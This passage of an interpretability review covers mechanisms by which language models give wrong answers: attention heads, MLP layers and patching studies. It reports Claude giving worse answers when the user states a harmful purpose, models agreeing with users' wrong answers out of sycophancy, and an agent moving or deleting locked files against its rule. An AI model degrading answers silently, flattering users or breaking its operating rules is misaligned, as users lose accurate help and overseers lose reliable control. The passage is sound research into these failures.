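Restoring the attention is the more informative test. If late MLP layers amplify the heads' output, restoring the MLP outputs would recover part of the lead even if redirected attention caused the wrong answer.

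### When the user states a harmful purpose

The most direct evidence comes from a note in *Circuits Updates* by Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic. They gave 129 two-option questions to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then added a statement to each question suggesting that the user would do something harmful with the answer. Accuracy fell from 100% to 48.1%. The team calls the work preliminary and asks readers to treat it like experiments a colleague describes at a lab meeting.

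An accuracy of 48.1% is about what guessing between two options would give. A mechanism that reliably reversed the answer would push accuracy towards 0%. This suggests that the harmful purpose makes the choice more random, although a mechanism that reversed half of the answers would give the same result.

The first of Goel and colleagues' three hypotheses was that the harmful context changes which option the model represents as true. They checked this with the "correct answer" features that normally draw the heads' attention. These features were less active than usual, but in 93% of cases they were still more active on the correct option than on the wrong one, so the model usually still marked the right answer.

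The second hypothesis was a late reversal, perhaps in the final MLP layer. In that case, the heads that normally select the answer should still have attended more to the correct option. Instead, they attended similarly to both options, often more to the wrong one, and then frequently carried the wrong answer forward.

The evidence favored the third hypothesis, that refusal features interfere with the heads. One feature, labeled "refuse and redirect", stood out. In ordinary conversations, it is active when the model detects harm in a request and offers an alternative. In the answer-selecting heads, this feature on the query side combined with "harm detection" features on the key side to lower the attention score. The interaction was 3.4 standard deviations below the average for 1,000 random feature pairs.

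The "refuse and redirect" feature barely interacted with the "correct answer" features, so it doesn't seem to target the right answer as such. Presumably the right option carries more of the harm signal because it would be more useful to someone planning harm. For example, if a "correct answer" feature gives the right option a score of 2 and the wrong one a score of 0, the right option gets 88% of the attention. If the harm signal then lowers the right option's score by 2.5, its share falls to 38%, even though the "correct answer" feature hasn't changed.

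To test this, the researchers suppressed the "refuse and redirect" feature, and accuracy rose to 93%. Suppressing it only in the queries of some middle-layer heads raised accuracy just as much, and attention shifted back towards the correct options.

The query-only version is the best evidence against a late reversal. It left the feature in the residual stream, where late MLP layers could still read it, yet they didn't reverse the answer. Those layers might still have amplified the heads' output, because the experiment let their own outputs change in response.

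The key side of the mechanism is less clear. If harm detection on the correct option drives attention away, suppressing it there should restore the right answer, but this didn't work consistently. Strengthening harm detection on the wrong option raised accuracy to 81%, and required steering at more and earlier layers than suppressing "refuse and redirect" did.

Goel and colleagues don't explain this asymmetry, but they suggest that many features and layers may carry the harm signal, in which case suppressing one feature would leave the others in place. Strengthening one feature on the wrong option could still change which option the heads favor. Parts of the activations that their features don't capture also interact with "refuse and redirect".

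The base model answered every question correctly even with the harmful statement, so post-training contributes to the wrong answers. It may have created the mechanism behind them, or it may only have led the model to use an existing one in this setting.

### When the user suggests a wrong answer

Experiments on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong, test the same two explanations in open models. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) used four-option science questions that a model answered correctly until the user wrote something like "I believe the answer is (B)".

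For comparison, they also made prompts that contain no opinion but swap the labels of two options. The letter the model picks changes here too, but only because the right answer has a new label. They then patched the residual stream at the last position of the original prompt into each changed prompt, one layer at a time.

In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers, this began to restore the original letter at layer 17 when the labels had changed and around layer 12 when the user had stated an opinion. So the opinion reaches the last position before the model retrieves an answer, and a late reversal would require the opinion to act after that retrieval.

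The heads from layer 17 onwards had similar effects in both comparisons (correlation 0.85), which suggests that they retrieve answers whether or not the user states an opinion. Chen and colleagues trained classifiers to read the answer from these heads' outputs. The outputs strongly encoded the correct answer on the original prompts and the user's answer after the user stated an opinion. If the wrong answer came from a late reversal, the outputs should still have encoded the correct answer after the user stated an opinion.

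Some earlier heads carried the opinion. Ablating a few of them in Llama removed most of the sycophancy and barely affected accuracy on the original prompts. Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B showed the same pattern, but with the opinion spread over more heads. This fits Sun and colleagues' finding that a persuasive appeal changes the answer mostly by changing where a few heads attend.

*When Truth Is Overridden* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) converted the same Llama model's residual stream at each layer into scores for the four letters, as if the model stopped there. Without an opinion, the correct letter pulled ahead around layers 16 to 19, but with a wrong opinion it never built a strong lead. A late reversal should show a lead that forms and then collapses, so this result points away from one, although the paper describes the opinion as overriding what the model has learned. This evidence is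 weaker than the patching because the method can miss an answer that the model hasn't yet expressed as a letter.

The mechanism seems to differ when the user asks "Are you sure?" without suggesting another answer. Chen and colleagues ranked the early heads by their effect on the answer. Only four of the top ten heads for this question were also in the top ten for a stated opinion, compared with eight when the user described the wrong answer without naming it.

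Several of the heads specific to this kind of pushback encoded the model's original, correct answer, and the researchers conclude that these heads suppress it. Suppression is closer to a reversal than to redirected attention, but the heads they identify act before the late layers. The evidence for suppression is also indirect. Patching shows that these heads help change the answer, and the classifiers show that they encode the original one, but neither method measures whether the heads lower the original answer's score.

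Redirected attention may contribute here too. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) reports that heads linked to such reversals attend more to the user's disagreement, and less to earlier context, just before the second answer. The paper describes this as a correlation.

### Do late MLP layers suppress the losing option?

A late reversal would be more plausible if late MLP layers normally push down the losing option. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* tested this idea in Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, which has 36 layers. The study is mainly about choices between sooner and later rewards, but this test used a related task in which the model labels a goal as short-term (cooking dinner for the family) or long-term (becoming a top chef).

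The researchers used 160 pairs of goals that the model labeled correctly. They patched each layer's attention or MLP output at the last position from one prompt into the other, and measured

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{d_{\text{patched}} - d_{\text{corrupted}}}{d_{\text{clean}} - d_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

where $d$ is the logit difference between the two answers, "clean" is the prompt that supplies the output, and "corrupted" is the prompt that receives it. A value of 0 means the patch had no effect, and 1 means it fully restored the clean prompt's result.

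The researchers also measured the two answers' log-probabilities separately. Attention outputs mostly raised the right answer's log-probability and barely lowered the wrong one's. But the wrong answer became very unlikely by the end of the model, so they expected to find late MLP layers suppressing it.

The late MLP layers did not reverse the answer. The largest MLP effect was less than half of attention's 0.308, and the MLP layers with consistent effects mostly raised the right answer. When the right answer was "long", patching MLP layers 27 and 28 even made the wrong answer slightly more likely. The researchers conclude that many small contributions from both attention and MLP layers push down the losing answer.

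But log-probabilities are a poor way to tell whether a patch promotes the right answer or suppresses the wrong one. Suppose the right answer's logit starts 12 below the wrong answer's, and a patch reduces the gap to 8. If no other word has much probability, the right answer's log-probability rises by about 4, while the wrong answer's log-probability hardly changes because it still has nearly all of the probability. This happens whether the patch raises the right answer's logit or lowers the wrong one's.

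The results for the residual stream fit this explanation. As the researchers patched later and later layers, the right answer's log-probability was halfway to its clean value by layer 22, and the logit difference was halfway by layer 24. The wrong answer's log-probability did not get halfway until layer 25 or 27, depending on which answer was right. This late fall in the wrong answer's log-probability may therefore not require a separate suppression step.

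The logit differences don't have this problem, and they still suggest that most of the important MLP layers support the choice. The last layer, layer 35, is an exception. Patching in its output from a "short" prompt made "short" less likely, and patching in its output from a "long" prompt made "short" more likely. So a late MLP layer can oppose the model's answer without reversing it.

Late MLP layers were more important in the reward choices, where the model chose, for example, between $20,000 in six months and $500,000 in ten years, with or without a deadline. Across 71 pairs of prompts, attention at layers 24 and 21 and MLP layers 35 and 31 had the largest effects. MLP layer 35 supported the choice here, so its role seems to depend on the task.

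In one pair of these prompts, adding an eight-month deadline made the model switch from the $500,000 to the $20,000. Attention had sharp effects around layers 23 to 25, almost entirely near the position where the model writes its choice. MLP layers had smaller effects spread over layers 22 to 35. This looks more like attention heads retrieving the deadline and MLP layers adding to the result than like a late reversal, but it is a single example. None of these experiments involves a model abandoning a correct answer, so they are only indirect evidence about how that happens.

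### Cases that look like late reversals

The best candidate for a late reversal by MLP layers comes from a letter-counting task. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen, Llama and Gemma models how many times a letter appears in a word. The correct answer was always 1, 2 or 3, and the models' accuracy was close to the 33% expected from guessing. Yet in most layers, simple classifiers recovered the correct count from the activations at the end of the word more than 80% of the time.

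The researchers converted each layer's residual stream into probabilities and tracked the gap in probability between the model's answer and the correct one. In Llama-3.2-3B, the final MLP layer added about 7.5 percentage points to the gap, and the final attention heads added only 0.2. In Qwen2.5-3B, the last two MLP layers added about 4 and 8 points, and the final attention heads added 9.

This doesn't show that the model had chosen the correct count and then dropped it. The measurements include only wrong answers, so some layer has to make the gap positive by the end. The gap also grows if a layer raises "1" without lowering the correct count. In Qwen2.5-3B, the classifiers did worse at the last position, where the model answers, than at the end of the word, so part of the problem may be that the count doesn't fully reach the last position.

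Attention heads in the last layer can also work against the correct answer, as MLP layers can. *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) found that heads in GPT-2's last layer lower the score of the correct capital city, and that the last MLP layer amplifies this. Changing where the heads attend removed their part of the reduction.

A late layer can also make an answer wrong through attention. *Overthinking the Truth* (2023) studied models given prompts with mislabeled examples. Skipping the late layers made the models more accurate. In GPT-J, removing only the late attention heads helped about as much, while removing only the late MLP layers helped much less. The late heads could attend to the mislabeled examples, so attention caused this late error. When an answer gets worse in late layers, researchers therefore still have to test which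 components are responsible.

### Copying a label and producing a refusal

These results seem to conflict with those for refusals in free text, where MLP layers write most of the refusal after heads supply information about harm. The results may differ because heads can copy an option label from the prompt but not a refusal, which MLP layers have to produce. None of these studies tests this explanation directly.

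Research on negation gives this idea some support. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) reports that middle attention layers build a representation of "not Y", which later MLP layers help turn into an answer. When the prompt asked for operating systems that are not open source, a feature at MLP layer 21 promoted "Windows", which isn't in the prompt. The goal-labeling results also fit, because "short" and "long" both appear in the question and attention had the larger effect.

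Both MLP layers and attention heads can suppress words in the prompt, so the distinction can't be that MLP layers ignore those words. In *Promote, Suppress, Iterate* (2025), models listed several answers to one question, and both attention and MLP layers suppressed the answers already given. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) identifies a head in each of three models that attends to a repeated name and helps to lower its score. At most, the reconciliation explains which components write the chosen word, not which ones suppress the alternatives.

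The difference might also be unrelated to copying. The refusal experiments used open models and a score based on particular refusal words, while the harm experiment used Claude and measured accuracy. One refusal feature could also act in two ways, redirecting attention heads when there are options to attend to and otherwise activating MLP features that promote "Sorry".

A fairer test would give one model the same harmful requests in two formats, one where it chooses between (A) helping and (B) refusing, and one where it replies freely. For each format, the researcher would patch in attention from a harmless version of the request, then repeat the patch with the late MLP outputs held fixed. If the reconciliation is right, holding those outputs fixed should barely change the patch's effect on the choice of letter but block much of its effect on the free reply.

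Two results would be strong evidence against this explanation. First, restoring only the late MLP outputs might bring back the right letter while the heads still attend to the wrong option, which would be a true late reversal. Second, redirecting attention might change a free-text refusal just as much when the late MLP layers can't respond. A researcher could also put the exact refusal phrase in the prompt so that heads could copy it. If the MLP layers' share of the effect stayed the same, copying would probably not explain the difference.

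## Tool calls, commands and other decisions made over a long context

Most of the experiments so far used short questions with a few options. An AI agent chooses actions, such as tool calls or commands, and the facts that determine the right action may be thousands of tokens back in its prompt. Six studies from 2026 help show whether the earlier findings still hold for these choices. They all used open models and mostly examined one action at a time, so they show little about how a decision develops over a long task.

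### Choosing a tool

A tool call resembles a multiple-choice question, because the prompt lists the tools by name and the model has to output one of the names. In *Tool Calling Is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared attention heads with MLP layers on this task. In their prompt, the list of tools is followed by a request, such as a question about the weather, and the start of an answer, so that the model's next token begins the tool's name. They replaced one component's output with its output on a request for a different tool and measured how much the original tool's score changed, averaged over 10 pairs of tools.

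| Model | Strongest head | Strongest MLP layer | Top five heads | Top five MLP layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 6.48 | 2.13 | 16.1 | 6.8 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.44 | 0.41 | 1.45 | 1.49 |

Attention is well ahead of the MLPs in Gemma, but the two are about equal in Qwen. Summing the effects of all components would favor attention in both models, partly because there are many more heads than MLP layers. Qwen has 1,152 heads and only 36 MLP layers, and its average MLP layer had about four times the effect of its average head.

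In another experiment, attention had more effect than the MLPs in both models. The researchers patched a whole layer's attention or MLP output at the last token only, using 16 pairs of prompts. Patching the most effective attention layer they report, about 70% of the way through each model, closed 44% of the gap between the two tools' scores in Gemma and 41% in Qwen. Patching the MLP outputs of the same layers closed only 2% and 3%.

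Patching the last MLP layer widened the gap by 0.24 in both models. This layer normally lowers the score of the tool the model is about to name, so patching in its output from the other request lowers the other tool's score. The MLP account predicts that patching this layer would narrow the gap. But the researchers let later MLP layers respond to the attention patches, so those layers may have amplified the heads' output.

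When the researchers patched the first layer's attention output in Qwen at every token where the two requests differed, they closed 0.99 of the gap, but this doesn't show where the model makes the choice. Patching the first layer's MLP output at the same tokens also closed 0.99, and the two outputs can't each be responsible for nearly the whole choice. Either patch effectively replaces one request with the other before the model has computed which tool to call, so everything the model computes afterward changes too.

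Wu and colleagues also found that part of the choice is present before the model expresses it as a name. For each tool, they averaged the residual stream at the last token over two or three example requests. They then added the difference between two tools' averages to the residual stream on a new request. Doing this at the last layer switched the call to the intended tool in 56–78% of pairs, depending on which of eight models they tested.

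At that depth, the addition works by raising the score of the tool's name. When the researchers removed the part of the addition that raises the scores of tool names, at most 2 of 210 pairs still switched. In the middle layers, removing the same part left 92–100% of the switches in the three models they examined. So the middle layers seem to represent which tool the request needs, and later layers turn this into a name. The experiment doesn't show whether heads or MLP layers do this conversion.

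### Decisions stored on earlier tokens

Patching only the last token can miss work that the model did while reading the prompt. Li (2026), in *Models Take Notes at Prefill*, studied this with decisions that depend on a policy. One prompt, of about 950 tokens, sets up a customer-support agent and gives the user's account role, a rule about that role, 30 irrelevant rules, a list of tools and a request for a refund. The agent should handle the request normally if the role is "verified_admin", but must escalate the case if it is "suspended_user".

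When a model reads a prompt, each attention layer stores keys and values for every token, which later tokens use to attend to it. Li replaced the stored keys and values for the role with those for the other role, but left those for later tokens unchanged. In Llama-3.1-8B, this recovered -0.03 of the change in the decision, where 1 is the full change. Recomputing everything after the role recovered all of it. The model had apparently already computed the decision and stored it on later tokens, such as the punctuation at the end of the rule.

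Those tokens might only hold a copy of the role. To check, Li kept the role the same and changed one token in the rule so that the role now required the opposite action. Transplanting the keys and values of the later tokens carried essentially the whole change in the decision, while transplanting those of the changed token carried none, so the later tokens store a conclusion. When the model only had to look up a value in the prompt, the value's own tokens carried between 0.25 and 0.63 of the effect, as we'd expect if the model partly copies the answer from them.

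Both attention heads and MLP layers write the stored conclusion. At one of the tokens that hold it, attention supplied about 60% of the difference between the two conclusions in Llama, 82–92% in Gemma-2-9B, and roughly half in Qwen3-8B and Mistral-7B. These figures count only direct contributions, so they exclude any processing by MLP layers at other tokens before the heads moved the information.

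A few heads then read the conclusion at the last token. In Llama, patching the most important head recovered 0.19 of the decision, patching five heads recovered 0.59, and 12 recovered 0.78. In the other three models, 12 heads recovered 0.72 to 0.82, while random heads recovered almost nothing. Llama's strongest reading head is in layer 26 of 32 (counting from zero), later than the heads that carried the effect of persuasion. These tests used only 12 prompts per model and didn't hold the later MLP layers fixed.

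These heads mostly pass on a decision that the model has already reached, so a researcher who studied only the last token could wrongly credit them with making it. Replacing the stored conclusion with the opposite one moved the decision 68–82% of the way to the other action, compared with 18–32% for replacing the rest of the text after the changed token in the rule.

Intervening on a single feature could also mislead. One sparse autoencoder feature in Llama perfectly predicted which of two conclusions the model would reach, but setting it to its value for the opposite conclusion had almost no effect on the decision. Changing the top ten features together recovered half of the effect.

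### Commands from an agent that tracks a changing state

Policy prompts state the relevant fact directly, but an agent often has to work it out from a series of events. *Computation, Not Memory* (Mouseli and Moayedi, 2026) gives Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B a task of this kind. The agent has to archive unlocked log files without touching locked ones. It is occasionally told that a file's lock has changed, but not whether the file is now locked.

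The researchers compared what determines the agent's command with what determines its answer to the question "Is this file currently locked?" They used pairs of histories that differed in the file's initial lock state, and patched the residual stream from one to the other at one layer and one group of tokens. The answer depended mostly on the question's tokens, while the command depended much more on the history after the original statement about the lock. Patching this part of the history recovered up to 0.57 of the difference in the command's log-probability in Qwen3-8B and 0.39 in Qwen3.5-9B.

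This fits Li's finding that models store conclusions on later tokens. The comparison is a bit uneven, though, because the question adds many tokens on which the model can gather information about the lock, while the prompt for a command adds only "CMD:". The patches also replaced the whole residual stream, so they can't show whether heads or MLP layers produced the effect.

A classifier that reads the lock state from the model is a poor guide to changing the model's output. The classifier could tell almost perfectly from the last token whether a file was locked, but patching along its direction recovered at most 0.02 of the effect on the model's answer about the lock. Even when Mouseli and Moayedi put an accurate table of the locks just before the command, 32% of Qwen3-8B's attempts to move or delete a file broke the rule, down from 49% without the table. When the model reasoned in text first,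 6% of attempts broke it.

Reasoning also changes what the command depends on. The researchers gave Qwen3-8B a history in which a file was locked, followed by reasoning written for a history in which it was unlocked. The agent moved the locked file in 43 of 114 cases, about as often as it moved the unlocked file with the same reasoning (45 cases). Changing only the reasoning's explicit statements about the lock almost never changed whether the agent moved the file, so the command seems to follow the plan in the reasoning.

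If an agent has already written "I should move beta.log", the attention heads active when it writes the command may only be copying this plan. An experiment that patches components only at the command would then explain how the model copied the decision, but not how it made that decision.

### Choosing among thousands of codes

Medical coding tests copying with a much longer prompt. Saha Roy (2026), in *Characterize Then Distill*, gave Qwen3-14B hospital discharge summaries and a list of 5,651 diagnosis codes, about 106,000 tokens in total. The model reasoned in text and wrote each code one token at a time. The first letter of a code such as "N18.9" indicates its chapter, a broad area of medicine.

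Ablating the top eight of the model's 1,600 heads removed 62% of its preference for the letter it wrote. Copying their outputs into another patient's case, where the model favored a different letter, restored 67% of the preference. Copying the top 40 restored 86%, compared with 4% for 40 random heads. The same heads had these effects in nearly every summary, which is good evidence that a few heads can largely determine a choice even when the prompt is very long.

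These results don't show how much the MLP layers contributed. On Saha Roy's scale, a score of 1 means that a group of heads does as well as all 1,600. Copying the outputs of all the heads would restore the original preference however much the MLP layers contribute, because the MLP layers at that token would receive the same inputs as in the original run and produce the same outputs. A score of 0.67 is therefore compatible with a large role for late MLP layers that respond to the heads.

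The study has better evidence about what the heads read. One head attended strongly to the lines of the code list for the chosen chapter, and blocking its attention to them removed 70% of its effect. Another head mattered when the model wrote a code similar to one it had already mentioned, such as "N18.9" after "N18.1". This head gave 33% of its attention to the earlier code. Blocking that attention removed all of the head's effect, while blocking its attention to comparable text elsewhere removed none.

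This doesn't show that the head compares the two codes. When Saha Roy replaced the earlier code in the reasoning, the model's preference for the new code fell, but Saha Roy detected no difference between replacing it with filler and replacing it with a different code. The preference may have fallen simply because the replacement disrupted the text.

When forced to answer early, the model could sometimes name the right chapter before it wrote the letter. In 36% of cases, it became able to do so during the reasoning since the previous code, typically seven tokens before the letter. The heads behind this early answer were mostly in the middle layers, and the top eight did not overlap with the top eight for the letter itself.

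But ablating a group of these earlier heads reduced the preference for the letter only 23% as much as it reduced the preference in the early answer. An answer can therefore be available early without the final choice depending on it much. In Li's experiments, by contrast, changing the stored conclusion usually changed the decision.

### A choice that starts in an MLP neuron

None of these experiments measured a head's effect with the later MLP layers held fixed. *When Every Choice Is Correct* (Huang and Liu, 2026) did this in a much simpler setting, where Qwen3-4B picks a whole number from 1 to 30. For one wording of the request, the model answered 17, but it answered 15 when the researchers increased the activation of one MLP neuron in layer 29 (of 36, counting from zero) at the token before the answer.

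Both numbers begin with 1, and the researchers stopped the edit before the model processed that digit. The edit could therefore affect the second digit only if heads attended back to the earlier token and read its changed keys and values. Restoring the keys and values in layers 32 and 33 reversed about 68% of the shift from 7 to 5. Restoring the values alone reversed about 54%, and restoring the keys alone about 14%. These results don't separate what the heads read from where they attended, because restoring either one can also alter the queries of later layers.

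Head 26 in layer 33 was an important reader. The researchers restored part of its original output, then did the same for the layer's other 31 heads together. They repeated both tests while holding the outputs of the last two MLP layers fixed. The table shows the resulting shift towards 7 and away from 5, in nats.

| Heads changed | Immediate contribution | Final effect | Final effect with MLP layers held |
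|---|---|---|---|
| Head 26 | 0.022 | 0.153 | 0.033 |
| The other 31 heads | 0.023 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

Head 26 and the other heads together make almost identical immediate contributions, so a ranking by direct effect would not show the difference between them. About 78% of head 26's final effect depended on how the last two MLP layers responded, compared with about 9% for the other heads. Head 26 therefore resembles Model D, in which MLP features amplify a head's signal, while the other heads together are closer to Model A, in which the signal goes straight to the output.

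In this example, an MLP neuron starts the change, attention carries it to the next token, and later MLP layers amplify part of it. An explanation based only on attention or only on MLPs would leave out at least one of these steps.

This example is unusual, though. Huang and Liu chose the prompt because the edit switched the model's answer. The model was already close to a tie, with 17 leading 15 by 0.39 nats, compared with a median lead of about 20 nats across 18 prompts. On a second prompt, the same neuron and head still had an effect, but the answer stayed at 17. The experiment also began with an artificial edit, so it can't explain why the model normally prefers 17.

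### Earlier answers and larger models

In a long conversation, a model's earlier answers become part of the context for its next choice. Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, measured this in 22 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The model received one yes-or-no question, such as "Is chess a sport?", with the answer already filled in as "Yes" or "No". It then answered another question about the same thing, such as "Is chess physically demanding?" The effect of the first answer, or coupling, is

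$$\kappa = \ell(\text{second question} \mid \text{first answer Yes}) - \ell(\text{second question} \mid \text{first answer No})$$

where $\ell$ is the log-odds of answering "Yes". If the log-odds are 1.5 after "Yes" and 0.5 after "No", the coupling is 1. The two conversations differ in only one token, so any difference must start there.

The first answer's influence depends largely on one direction in the residual stream, which is shared across topics. Removing this direction over a range of layers left at most 17% of the coupling in every model. The heads that pass the influence on to the second answer differ much more between models. Armstrong ranked the heads on one set of topics, then patched the top ten on another set. The table shows the share of the coupling these ten heads carried in instruction-tuned models, with each model's size in billions of parameters (B).

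| Model family | Share carried by the top ten heads |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 1.07 (0.5B), 1.44 (1.5B), 0.70 (3B), 0.41 (7B), 0.61 (14B), 0.58 (32B), 0.28 (72B) |
| Qwen3 | 1.06 (0.6B), 0.61 (1.7B), 0.69 (4B), 0.48 (8B), 0.59 (14B), 0.41 (32B) |
| Llama-3.1 | 0.79 (8B), 0.40 (70B) |
| Gemma-2 | 0.42 (9B), 0.48 (27B) |

Ten heads accounted for the whole effect in the smallest models but only 0.28 to 0.40 of it in the two largest. A share above 1 means that the other heads, on balance, have the opposite effect. The share doesn't fall steadily with model size, and part of the decline may be because ten heads are a smaller fraction of a larger model. The two largest models also ran with compressed 4-bit weights.

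How much of the coupling the top ten heads carry depends on training as well as model size. In Qwen2.5-7B, they carried 1.06 of the coupling in the base version and 0.41 in the instruction-tuned version. Mistral-7B showed a similar difference.

Findings about small groups of heads may therefore not hold in larger models. The persuasion study found one or two dominant heads in models with 4 to 12 billion parameters, and the results above for small groups of heads in medical coding and policy decisions come from models with at most 14 billion. Patching groups of heads as well as single ones is especially important in a much larger model.

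The heads' role can also change with the prompt. In Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, the top ten heads carried 1.24 of the coupling when the system prompt asked the model to answer as a person taking a survey. When the prompt asked it to act as a helpful assistant, the same heads carried -0.70, so they pushed against the overall effect. The share of question pairs in which the first answer pulled the second in the same direction rose from 12% to 81%. Even within one model, a researcher would need to retest the heads on the kind of prompt the model will receive.
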